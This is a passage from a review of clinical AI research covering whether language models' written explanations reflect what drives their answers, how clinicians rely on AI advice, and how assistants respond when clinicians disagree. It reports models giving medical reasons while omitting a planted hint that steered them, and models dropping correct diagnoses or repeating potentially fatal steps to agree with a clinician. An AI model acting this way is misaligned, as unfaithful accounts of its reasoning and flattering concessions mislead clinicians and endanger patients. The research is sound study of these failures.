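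Checking whether explanation methods agree is less informative than it seems. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists inconsistency between methods among the reasons for doubt, but two methods can differ because they measure different things. In the earlier pneumonia formula with a product term, removing the image lowered the log-odds by 3, while the image's Shapley share was 2.5, and both figures were correct. Methods can also agree and still be wrong, since two methods built on the same gradients can share the same error.

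### Testing written reasons

A model's written explanation can leave out a fact that affected its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured this by using a second language model to change one fact at a time in a question, such as the patient's age. For each fact, they estimated how much the change shifted the distribution of the tested model's answers and how often its explanations cited that fact as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the facts that most affect the answers. In one medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer depended more on the patient's mental status than on any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned mental status.

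In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found a larger omission when they gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong option as correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
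| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

It can be reasonable for a model to accept an answer it is given, but its explanation is unfaithful if it presents medical reasons for that answer and omits the hint. If a doctor mentions the diagnosis she suspects, such a model may return the same diagnosis with a list of supporting findings.

An explanation can also cite things that made no difference to the answer. Afolabi and colleagues had three models quote the words in the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. They also report that the removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. That comparison is weak, because ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and the accuracy of all three models fell slightly overall.

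*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test on six mostly smaller models and 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer (21% when the answer was right and 40% when it was wrong). The researchers took this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

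A low score can also have an innocent cause. If a patient has a cough, a fever, crackles in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray, pneumonia remains the best answer without the fever. A doctor who honestly cited all four signs would still score zero. Easy questions tend to have this kind of surplus evidence, and models tend to answer them correctly. When a model gives two options similar probabilities, almost any edit can change its answer. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores on harder questions and on questions where a model's answers varied from run to run, as this explanation predicts. They also stress that their test measures only how the output responds to edits.

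In one study, two models often agreed on an answer while sharing under 10% of the concepts they cited. But repeated runs of the same model overlapped just as little, between 3% and 13%, so the low overlap may largely reflect differences in wording.

Researchers can also change the evidence and check whether the written reasoning takes account of the change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited exam questions, for example by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever" or by swapping "acute" and "chronic". In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. When a question about acute mountain sickness was changed to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

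Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that 98.5% of the edits had not clearly changed the correct option. Some edits altered the patient's age or sex, which a sound reasoner may ignore when it has no bearing on the question. The 72.9% is therefore not a rate of faulty reasoning.

The same study has stronger evidence that doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions. Xu and colleagues cut short, deleted or altered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, was about zero. Reasoning first also gave no median improvement over answering directly in nine of the open models. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They don't claim that the reasoning misdescribes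 what does drive the answer, and it may still help a reader check the answer.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, report the opposite for two models that read medical images. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as whether a finding was present, so that the text implied a different answer, and then made the model answer immediately. LLaVA-Med gave the new answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. When the same text appeared as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%.

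The difference probably comes from the tasks. Bhowal and colleagues used questions with short answers, mostly yes or no, that one sentence of reasoning can settle, and their models could not redo their reasoning. The models in the study by Xu and colleagues still had the full exam question and could work out the answer again. Reasoning that drives the answer can also have little to do with the patient. LLaVA-Med, for example, answered "yes" to every question about a finding in the swapped-film tests. In both models, the answers followed changes between left and right least often, and confusing the two could send a surgeon to the wrong side.

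*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate such reasoning. The tests so far rely mainly on exam questions and short answers about images, so researchers know little about how faithful a model's reasons are when it writes freely about a hospital patient.

### Explanation or proof of reliability

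Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that trust in a tool should not be based on explanations of single cases. A heat map marks a region, but the clinician has to guess what in that region mattered, and she will tend to assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults across many cases. For reassurance at the bedside, they would rely on thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, and they caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

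In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a philosophical basis for that position. They hold that a belief can be justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, even if nobody understands how the process works. Evidence of reliability includes validation, robustness under changed conditions and a record of past successes and failures. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand, because trials show the drugs work. Durán and Jongsma add that a result's reliability does not by itself justify acting on it, and that doctors must still deliberate about what to do. Hart could therefore have accepted the sepsis alert as reliable and refused the fluids without contradicting himself.

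Defenders of explanations reply that a doctor has to evaluate a conclusion about one patient. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that explanations should let physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial, so that they can judge the output and discuss it with the patient. It also concedes that every current approach is somewhat unsatisfactory. Experiments with clinicians don't clearly favour either side. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

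Both camps are partly right about disagreements. Validation is the better guide to whether a tool deserves attention, and the tests above give little reason to trust a tool with a poor record because its written explanation is persuasive or its heatmap highlights a plausible part of an image. But a tool's average accuracy can't show that it received a blood pressure of 60 when the nurse measured 160. A list of the values it received would show the error, and the nurse can check the list against the patient without trusting any estimate of how much each value affected the recommendation.

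Validation studies tend to report a tool's accuracy over all patients, but a clinician who disagrees with the tool needs to know how often it is right when they disagree. Few hospitals can calculate this, because they seldom record the clinician's judgement before she sees the tool's output.

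## Experiments on trust, reliance and explanations

Researchers can ask a clinician for a diagnosis, show her the tool's output and ask again. They usually choose cases with a known diagnosis, so they can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Clinicians in these experiments accepted a fair amount of wrong advice and rejected a good deal of right advice. Explanations sometimes helped them tell right advice from wrong, but in several experiments explanations made people more likely to accept both.

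### Two measures of reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If the clinician and the tool give the same answer, she has nothing to follow or resist, so the informative cases are those in which only one of them is right. Two rates describe what happens in those cases:

helpful switch rate = cases where she changed to the tool's right answer / all cases where she was wrong and the tool was right

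harmful switch rate = cases where she gave up her right answer / all cases where she was right and the tool was wrong

With perfect reliance, clinicians would switch from a wrong answer to the tool's right one 100% of the time, and from a right answer to the tool's wrong one 0% of the time. A clinician who always follows the tool scores 100% on both rates, and one who ignores it scores 0% on both. Some researchers report "relative self-reliance" instead of the harmful switch rate. This is the share of clinicians who kept their right answer when the tool was wrong, so the two measures add up to 100%.

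Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians corrected a wrong answer or gave up a right one after seeing AI advice. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each physician answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

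The effect on accuracy depends on these rates and on how often each kind of case occurs:

change in accuracy = share of cases where only the tool is right × helpful switch rate − share of cases where only the clinician is right × harmful switch rate

The calculated gain in accuracy is 23.2% × 0.64 − 6.5% × 0.35, or about 12.6 percentage points. The observed gain was 11.8 points because physicians also gave up six right answers that CORA had agreed with. Most of the gain came from CORA being right far more often than the physician when they disagreed. If CORA had been right in only a third of those disagreements, the same rates of 0.64 and 0.35 would have lowered accuracy.

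CORA answered 87.5% of cases correctly, so physicians who accepted every answer would have done better than the physicians in the study. But they would have caught none of CORA's errors, and their harmful switch rate would have been 100%. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether clinicians are checking the tool.

### What trust ratings and override rates miss

In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust asked participants to rate their own trust. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 18 studies measured what clinicians did, most commonly how often they agreed with the tool. This measure also counts cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer alone.

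Trust and behaviour can come apart. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject recommendations on 21 short written cases each. They had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong on purpose. Participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748, exactly half. They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. (That count includes some decisions that participants didn't make within a 45-second limit; without these it falls to 86 of 654.)

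Overall, the participants accepted 942 of 1,428 recommendations, or 66%. A group that accepted all 680 correct recommendations and 262 of the wrong ones would have had the same acceptance rate but made far fewer mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the recommendation, so nobody can tell how many switched from a right answer and how many had no answer to begin with.

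Override rates have the same weakness, and developers can lower them without improving a single decision. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a system using confidence scores cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%. No clinician overrode anything in this study. The researchers took the records of 6,689 heart patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and had a language model produce a diagnosis for each. The model also rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then decided whether to accept the diagnosis:

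score = *a* × confidence + *b* × similarity to the recorded diagnosis + *c* × a rating for length

The researchers counted an override if the score fell below a threshold. The rate fell as they repeatedly adjusted the weights and thresholds.

The formula takes some account of correctness through the similarity term, and the researchers say that they penalised false acceptances more heavily than overrides when setting thresholds. But they don't report how many of the accepted diagnoses were right. For the cases that the model rated clearest, the weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, and the threshold was 0.55. A diagnosis with the highest confidence (1.0), the lowest similarity allowed (0.1) and a suitable length (1.0) would score 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73, so the formula would accept it even though it barely resembled the recorded diagnosis.

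The finding that confident diagnoses had few overrides also follows partly from the formula, which gives confidence the largest weight for most cases. A hospital could not use the formula on a new patient, because the formula needs the diagnosis that doctors recorded. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their figures with physicians' real overrides in later work. Until they do, the drop from 87.64% to 33.29% is not evidence about clinicians' trust.

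### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), an early experiment, shows that wrong advice can strongly affect specialists. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

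| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the cases with misleading suggestions. The radiologists did not rate the same films without suggestions, so they might have made some of the errors anyway.

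Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI system in some cases and to a radiologist in others. Physicians followed wrong advice under either label, and those with less experience reading X-rays followed it more.

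*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos with and without an AI tool. Pathologists had confirmed every case, so the reference standard was strong. The study reports counts for 1,034 cases, with enough detail to calculate both switch rates.

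| First answer and tool | Cases | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist wrong, tool right | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| Endoscopist right, tool wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) |

The endoscopists resisted wrong advice slightly better than the physicians who used CORA, but accepted correct advice much less often. The endoscopists' tool was right in 85% of cases, while they were right in 69% without it and 74% with it. In interviews, they often couldn't say why they had disregarded its advice, except that it "did not feel right".

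Endoscopists changed 31 of their 710 initially correct answers, or 4%, whereas the paper's abstract says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses changed to incorrect ones. The 9% is the share of all 122 changed answers in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct answer that the tool agreed with, which happened 11 times. Blind trust in the tool would have raised the share of cases diagnosed correctly by about 11 percentage points. The paper suggests a gain of about 16%, but that leaves out the 55 cases that endoscopists got right against the tool's advice.

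Only four of the 22 endoscopists were experts. They gave up right answers for wrong advice about as often as the others (5 of 18 cases against 15 of 52), and took right advice less often (16 of 57 against 70 of 183). With so few experts, these differences are only suggestive. The tool's coloured marking stayed on the screen continuously in 82% of the endoscopists' successful corrections but in only 38% of their mistaken changes. An endoscopist who had been told to look for flickering could therefore treat it as a reason to doubt the advice.

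*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians learn from a tool's mistakes, which none of the experiments above shows. It reports two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another, deciding whether to give a drug and seeing at once whether the patient recovered. Labels that supposedly came from an AI system described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rate.

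In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
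| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own choices made the error hard to see. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other. At a 70% recovery rate, about 19 of the first group and 12 of the second would have recovered. The rates were equal, but a physician who remembered the number of recoveries would have thought the labels were right. The typical physician also left only about three patients with the favourable label untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug.

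Feedback alone therefore does not guarantee learning, although people who defend these collaborations often recommend it. In the first experiment, how reliable the physicians thought the system was did not predict how far they followed it. The experiments had no group without labels, so they don't show how much of the belief in a useless drug came from the labels, because people tend to overrate any treatment when most patients recover anyway. The difference of about 20 points between the two groups is the better estimate of the labels' effect. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, so they had no clinical reason to doubt it.

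### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Explanations may help clinicians reject an AI's answer when the reason behind it is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. They reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one, which tied a diagnosis to something such as the patient's age or weight. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that should have exposed the bias.

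Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 with the heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 with the heat maps, and the 2.2-point gap between those drops could easily be chance. The heat maps therefore did little to reveal a fault they should have made visible. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites the 11.3 figure as evidence that clinicians rely too much on language models, but this experiment didn't test a language model.

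*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the part of the film that supported the diagnosis, and the other compared the film with typical examples. The marked film made right advice more convincing: physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with it and 85.3% with the examples. When the advice was wrong, they were correct in only 23.6% of cases with the marked film and 26.1% with the examples.

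*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Nature Medicine, 4 August 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on written explanations. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two studies. In one, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mark in each was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the tool's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons by the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

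| What people saw | Tool right | Tool wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every format that raised the gain in accuracy when the tool was right also raised the loss when it was wrong, and the gain was about 0.6 times the loss in every row. The explanations made people follow the tool more but did not make them better at telling when to follow it. Written reasons came out ahead only because the tool was usually right. If it had been right half the time, the same gains and losses would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with written reasons and by 3.0 with the prediction alone.

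The other study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The tool was right for about 79% of the photographs. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the tool, and accuracy rose by 21.5 points when they used it. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 17.7 points when the tool gave written reasons and by 25.8 points when it gave only a prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reasons did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, so a physician who felt sure was more likely to be right.

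Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the tool's errors, but the physicians' low starting accuracy weakens that conclusion. They would have been right without help in about 210 of 1,836 cases, and if the tool's errors were spread evenly across cases, it was wrong in about 45 of those. The rate of harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, is therefore based on few cases. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, says more cautiously that the persuasive effect fades sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

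The CORA experiment tested a different kind of explanation, the sources cited for an answer. The physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and Chanda and colleagues then compared the physicians' switches.

| Physician's rating of the sources | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

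Physicians who found no support for a wrong answer from the system nearly always kept their own. They found support for almost half of the wrong answers in this group, and in those cases two in three accepted the system's answer.

Physicians also treated the ratings as much stronger evidence than they were. Among these disagreements, physicians found a supporting source in 71% of the cases where CORA was right and 48% of the cases where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Even when no source seemed to support it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements. Physicians who refused unsupported answers avoided 23 errors but missed 33 corrections. They could not have known this, because they had no record of CORA's accuracy in such cases.

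Chanda and colleagues did not run a version without sources, so the experiment can't show what the sources added. A physician may also have rated a source as supportive because she already found the answer convincing, although the instructions told her to judge the two separately.

Explanations are most likely to expose an error when they include something the clinician can check against her own knowledge. Several results in the review by Jackson and colleagues fit this. In two studies, clinicians trusted the tool less when its wrong advice came with an explanation. In one, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. But in three studies, clinicians did worse on wrong advice when it was explained. Clinicians find nothing to object to in a bad reason that looks medically sensible. In the dermatology study, the written reasons usually described features that were ambiguous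 or only partly present, rather than invented, and a reader without training cannot discount them.

Some results are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. The gain in average accuracy could have come from specialists accepting more correct advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both. Strong and colleagues found that features such as heat maps or confidence scores improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret in 38 of 53 studies, though clinicians can find a tool easier to interpret without making better decisions.

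### Expertise, attitudes and what clinicians say

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Expertise was the most common subject. AI improved experts and non-experts by similar amounts in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two. Experts trusted the tools less than non-experts in four of the five studies that examined trust. Experts' decisions agreed with the tool less often than non-experts' decisions in five studies, but there was no clear relationship in another five.

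A specialist who ignores a tool may know better, or may be rejecting useful advice. A study can distinguish these only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately, and only 13 of the 45 did so. In two of those, experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. The small group of expert endoscopists did not, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still erred in most cases where the advice was misleading. Expertise probably helps most when specialists can see the relevant evidence for themselves. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and largely kept their own answers, whereas the nurses in the study accepted half of the wrong recommendations on cases outside any specialty.

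Clinicians who begin with a poor opinion of AI tend to agree with it less. In two studies, such clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from another person. No study in the review measured whether attitudes affected accuracy, so it is unknown whether sceptical clinicians avoid more errors than they cause.

Explanations look more promising in surveys. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Understanding a tool's output increases trust, according to 45 of them, and the same number agreed that relying on AI too much puts patients at risk. In interviews with 11 clinicians, 7 preferred recommendations that link to evidence. In the CORA experiment, such links were associated with more helpful switches but also more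 harmful ones.

The experiments only partly support what these clinicians say about themselves. Among ten studies in the Jackson review that measured the effect of explanations on attitudes such as trust, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases came when the tool was explaining wrong advice, where a decrease is desirable. The survey question was about "understanding" in general, and clinicians probably imagined an explanation that was true and that they could follow. A fluent paragraph from a tool may not meet those conditions. The survey also had a small, voluntary sample, and several of its researchers work on a trial of a similar alert.

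In the survey, 43 of the 57 clinicians would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 25 would for a critically ill one. This may be sensible, since a mistake in intensive care does more harm and leaves less time to correct it. A single trust score for a tool therefore hides differences that matter to its users.

### What written cases leave out

Only two of the 45 studies in the Jackson review took place in real clinical settings. The others used surveys or simulations, and 12 of the 45 used advice that the researchers had written or controlled. Controlling the advice lets researchers calculate a harmful switch rate, but it also removes much of what clinicians do when they disagree with a tool.

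The most important thing missing from written cases is contextual information. The clinician usually has only the evidence the researchers put on the page. She can't ask about drugs the patient takes, repeat a blood pressure reading or notice a catheter. Many justified overrides depend on this kind of information, so a clinician may handle wrong advice better at the bedside than in a written case. She may also handle it worse, because she has other patients waiting and perhaps a supervisor who expects her to follow the alert.

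Experiments also tend to include far more wrong advice than a good tool would give, since researchers need enough errors to study. Advice was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases in the mammogram experiment and 11 of 21 in the nurse study. Participants who get feedback on several wrong recommendations have reason to become suspicious, whereas staff who have seen a tool succeed for months may look less closely when it fails. But nurses who receive mostly false alarms may learn to dismiss them all, as later evidence on overrides suggests.

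Experiments that allow only "accept" or "reject" cannot record partial or delayed acceptance. Choudhury and colleagues note that, in an earlier study, intensive care clinicians often accepted part of a treatment recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. A doctor who agrees with the tool about an infection might order the blood culture now but wait an hour before giving antibiotics.

The participants may not be typical. Vinas and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues recruited through online panels and relied on participants to report their own profession. Choudhury and colleagues analysed 68 of 113 participants, and could not say how many of the rest were ineligible and how many had left answers out. Such samples can show that a mistake is possible and common under set conditions, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens on a ward.

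Asking users for their own answer before they see the tool's output can affect their accuracy. In the dermatology study, both physicians and the public did worse on cases the tool got wrong when they saw its suggestion before forming an opinion. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the researchers suggested tools should make users commit to a diagnosis first. The pooled analysis of 52 clinical studies, by contrast, favoured showing the case and the output together. Both findings can be true, because seeing the output early may help when the tool is right, as it usually is, and hurt when it is wrong.

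Experiments that measure switching always ask clinicians for an answer before showing them the advice, so they may understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice that arrives before they have formed a judgment. A sepsis alert, for example, often appears before a nurse has examined the patient, so she has no earlier answer to switch from if she accepts a false alert.

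## Disagreement with conversational assistants

A nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert can only act on it or dismiss it. If she disagrees with a conversational assistant, she can give it a fact it lacked, ask for its reasons or tell it that it is wrong, and it may change its answer. The new answer may be better if she supplied a new fact. But language models also change their answers when a clinician contradicts them without new evidence, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the clinician was right.

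### A justified and an unjustified change of answer

Suppose Adam Hart had been using an assistant instead of receiving an alert. He types that an older woman has arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the assistant replies that she may have sepsis and needs intravenous fluids. When Hart adds that she has a dialysis catheter, the assistant advises against the usual volume of fluid and suggests asking a physician about a drug to raise her blood pressure. This change is justified because the catheter makes fluids riskier. If anything, the catheter makes sepsis more likely, because bacteria can enter the blood through it.

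Hart then types that he doesn't think she has sepsis. The assistant apologises, drops sepsis and blames her blood pressure tablets. The change is unjustified because Hart has given no new facts about the patient. His opinion deserves some weight, since he has examined her and may have noticed things he didn't type, but that is a weak reason to drop a condition that can kill quickly. A better reply would keep sepsis on the list and ask him what he saw.

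In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues report an exchange in which an assistant was right to change its answer. The assistant had stated that the patient in a written case had a fever, and a physician objected that the case did not mention one. The assistant agreed and corrected itself. The patient felt feverish, but the measured temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F. Anyone could check that correction against the case. Asking an assistant why it changed its answer is a less reliable check, because the reasons a model writes may not describe what produced the answer.

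### What a clinician's opinion does to the answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's notes change a model's answer. They took 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and tested 21 versions of eight models. Many of the versions differed only in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each version had to list possible diagnoses and next steps, such as tests, under three conditions:

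- It received the case alone.
- It also received an expert's notes, which listed the correct diagnosis among several others and gave sensible next steps.
- It received misleading notes instead. The researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make.

The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They ran every case 20 times in each condition.

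The models' answers moved sharply towards the notes anyway. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% without notes to 93.5% with the expert's notes. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The expert's notes made every version more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The misleading notes lowered that likelihood by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

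The misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis but did not argue against it. The models could list no more than seven diagnoses, so the clinician's suggestions may have displaced the correct one. Notes from real clinicians sometimes had a much larger effect. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the notes of physicians who had missed the diagnosis in an earlier study. In three of five cases, the notes made no difference. In another, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs without the notes and in 2% with them.

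### Better reasoning or echoing

The average gain of 20.4 points does not show that the models reasoned better, because the expert's notes contained the answer and a model that copied the list would also have gained. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their study, like any that shows the model notes containing the correct diagnosis, cannot separate copying from better reasoning. They could, however, measure how many more of the clinician's items appeared in the answer than when the model worked alone. The correct diagnosis also moved into first place more often in all 21 versions. That suggests some reasoning about the list, but a model that had missed the diagnosis could also copy it and put it first by luck.

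The next steps give better evidence of copying. GPT-4o repeated 95.8% of the expert's helpful steps in more than half of its runs. It also repeated, at least once in 20 runs, 77.8% of the misleading steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. The Gemini models repeated fewer harmful steps but also fewer helpful ones.

These figures overstate the clinician's influence on some models because they include steps that a model would have proposed anyway. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its overlap with the harmful steps was at most about half a percentage point higher than when it worked alone. The misleading notes therefore probably caused very little of that repetition.

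The researchers tested three models with notes that began by saying the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, and this short warning reduced the copying. Misleading notes had lowered GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The warning closed that gap without reducing the benefit of expert notes, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. A clinician who is confidently wrong will not add such a warning, so hospital software would have to add it to everyone's notes.

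Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the model repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

### Arguing with a model

Lopez and colleagues then tested how the models responded to disagreement. They used conversations in which the model had already listed the correct diagnosis, and asked it to choose the most likely one. If it chose wrongly, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. An ideal model would switch if and only if its first choice was wrong.

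The last column of the table gives the chance that a physician is right once the model has switched to her diagnosis. The calculation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the two disagreed and that each was equally likely to be right before they argued.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
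| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

Lopez and colleagues call models such as GPT-4o conformist, because they switched whether or not the clinician was right. A physician who persuades GPT-4o has therefore learned almost nothing about whether she is right. They call the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 dogmatic, because these seldom switched. When GPT-5 with reasoning does switch, that is fairly good evidence that the physician is right. Its refusal to switch lowers her chance of being right only from 50% to about 44%, because it also rejected about three quarters of the correct arguments. A refusal from GPT-5 without reasoning lowers it to 20%.

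The rates come from hard published cases, and a model probably errs most often on the hardest of them, so the last column is only a rough guide to ordinary practice. Newer models may also behave differently. But a physician cannot tell which kind of model she is using from a single polite concession.

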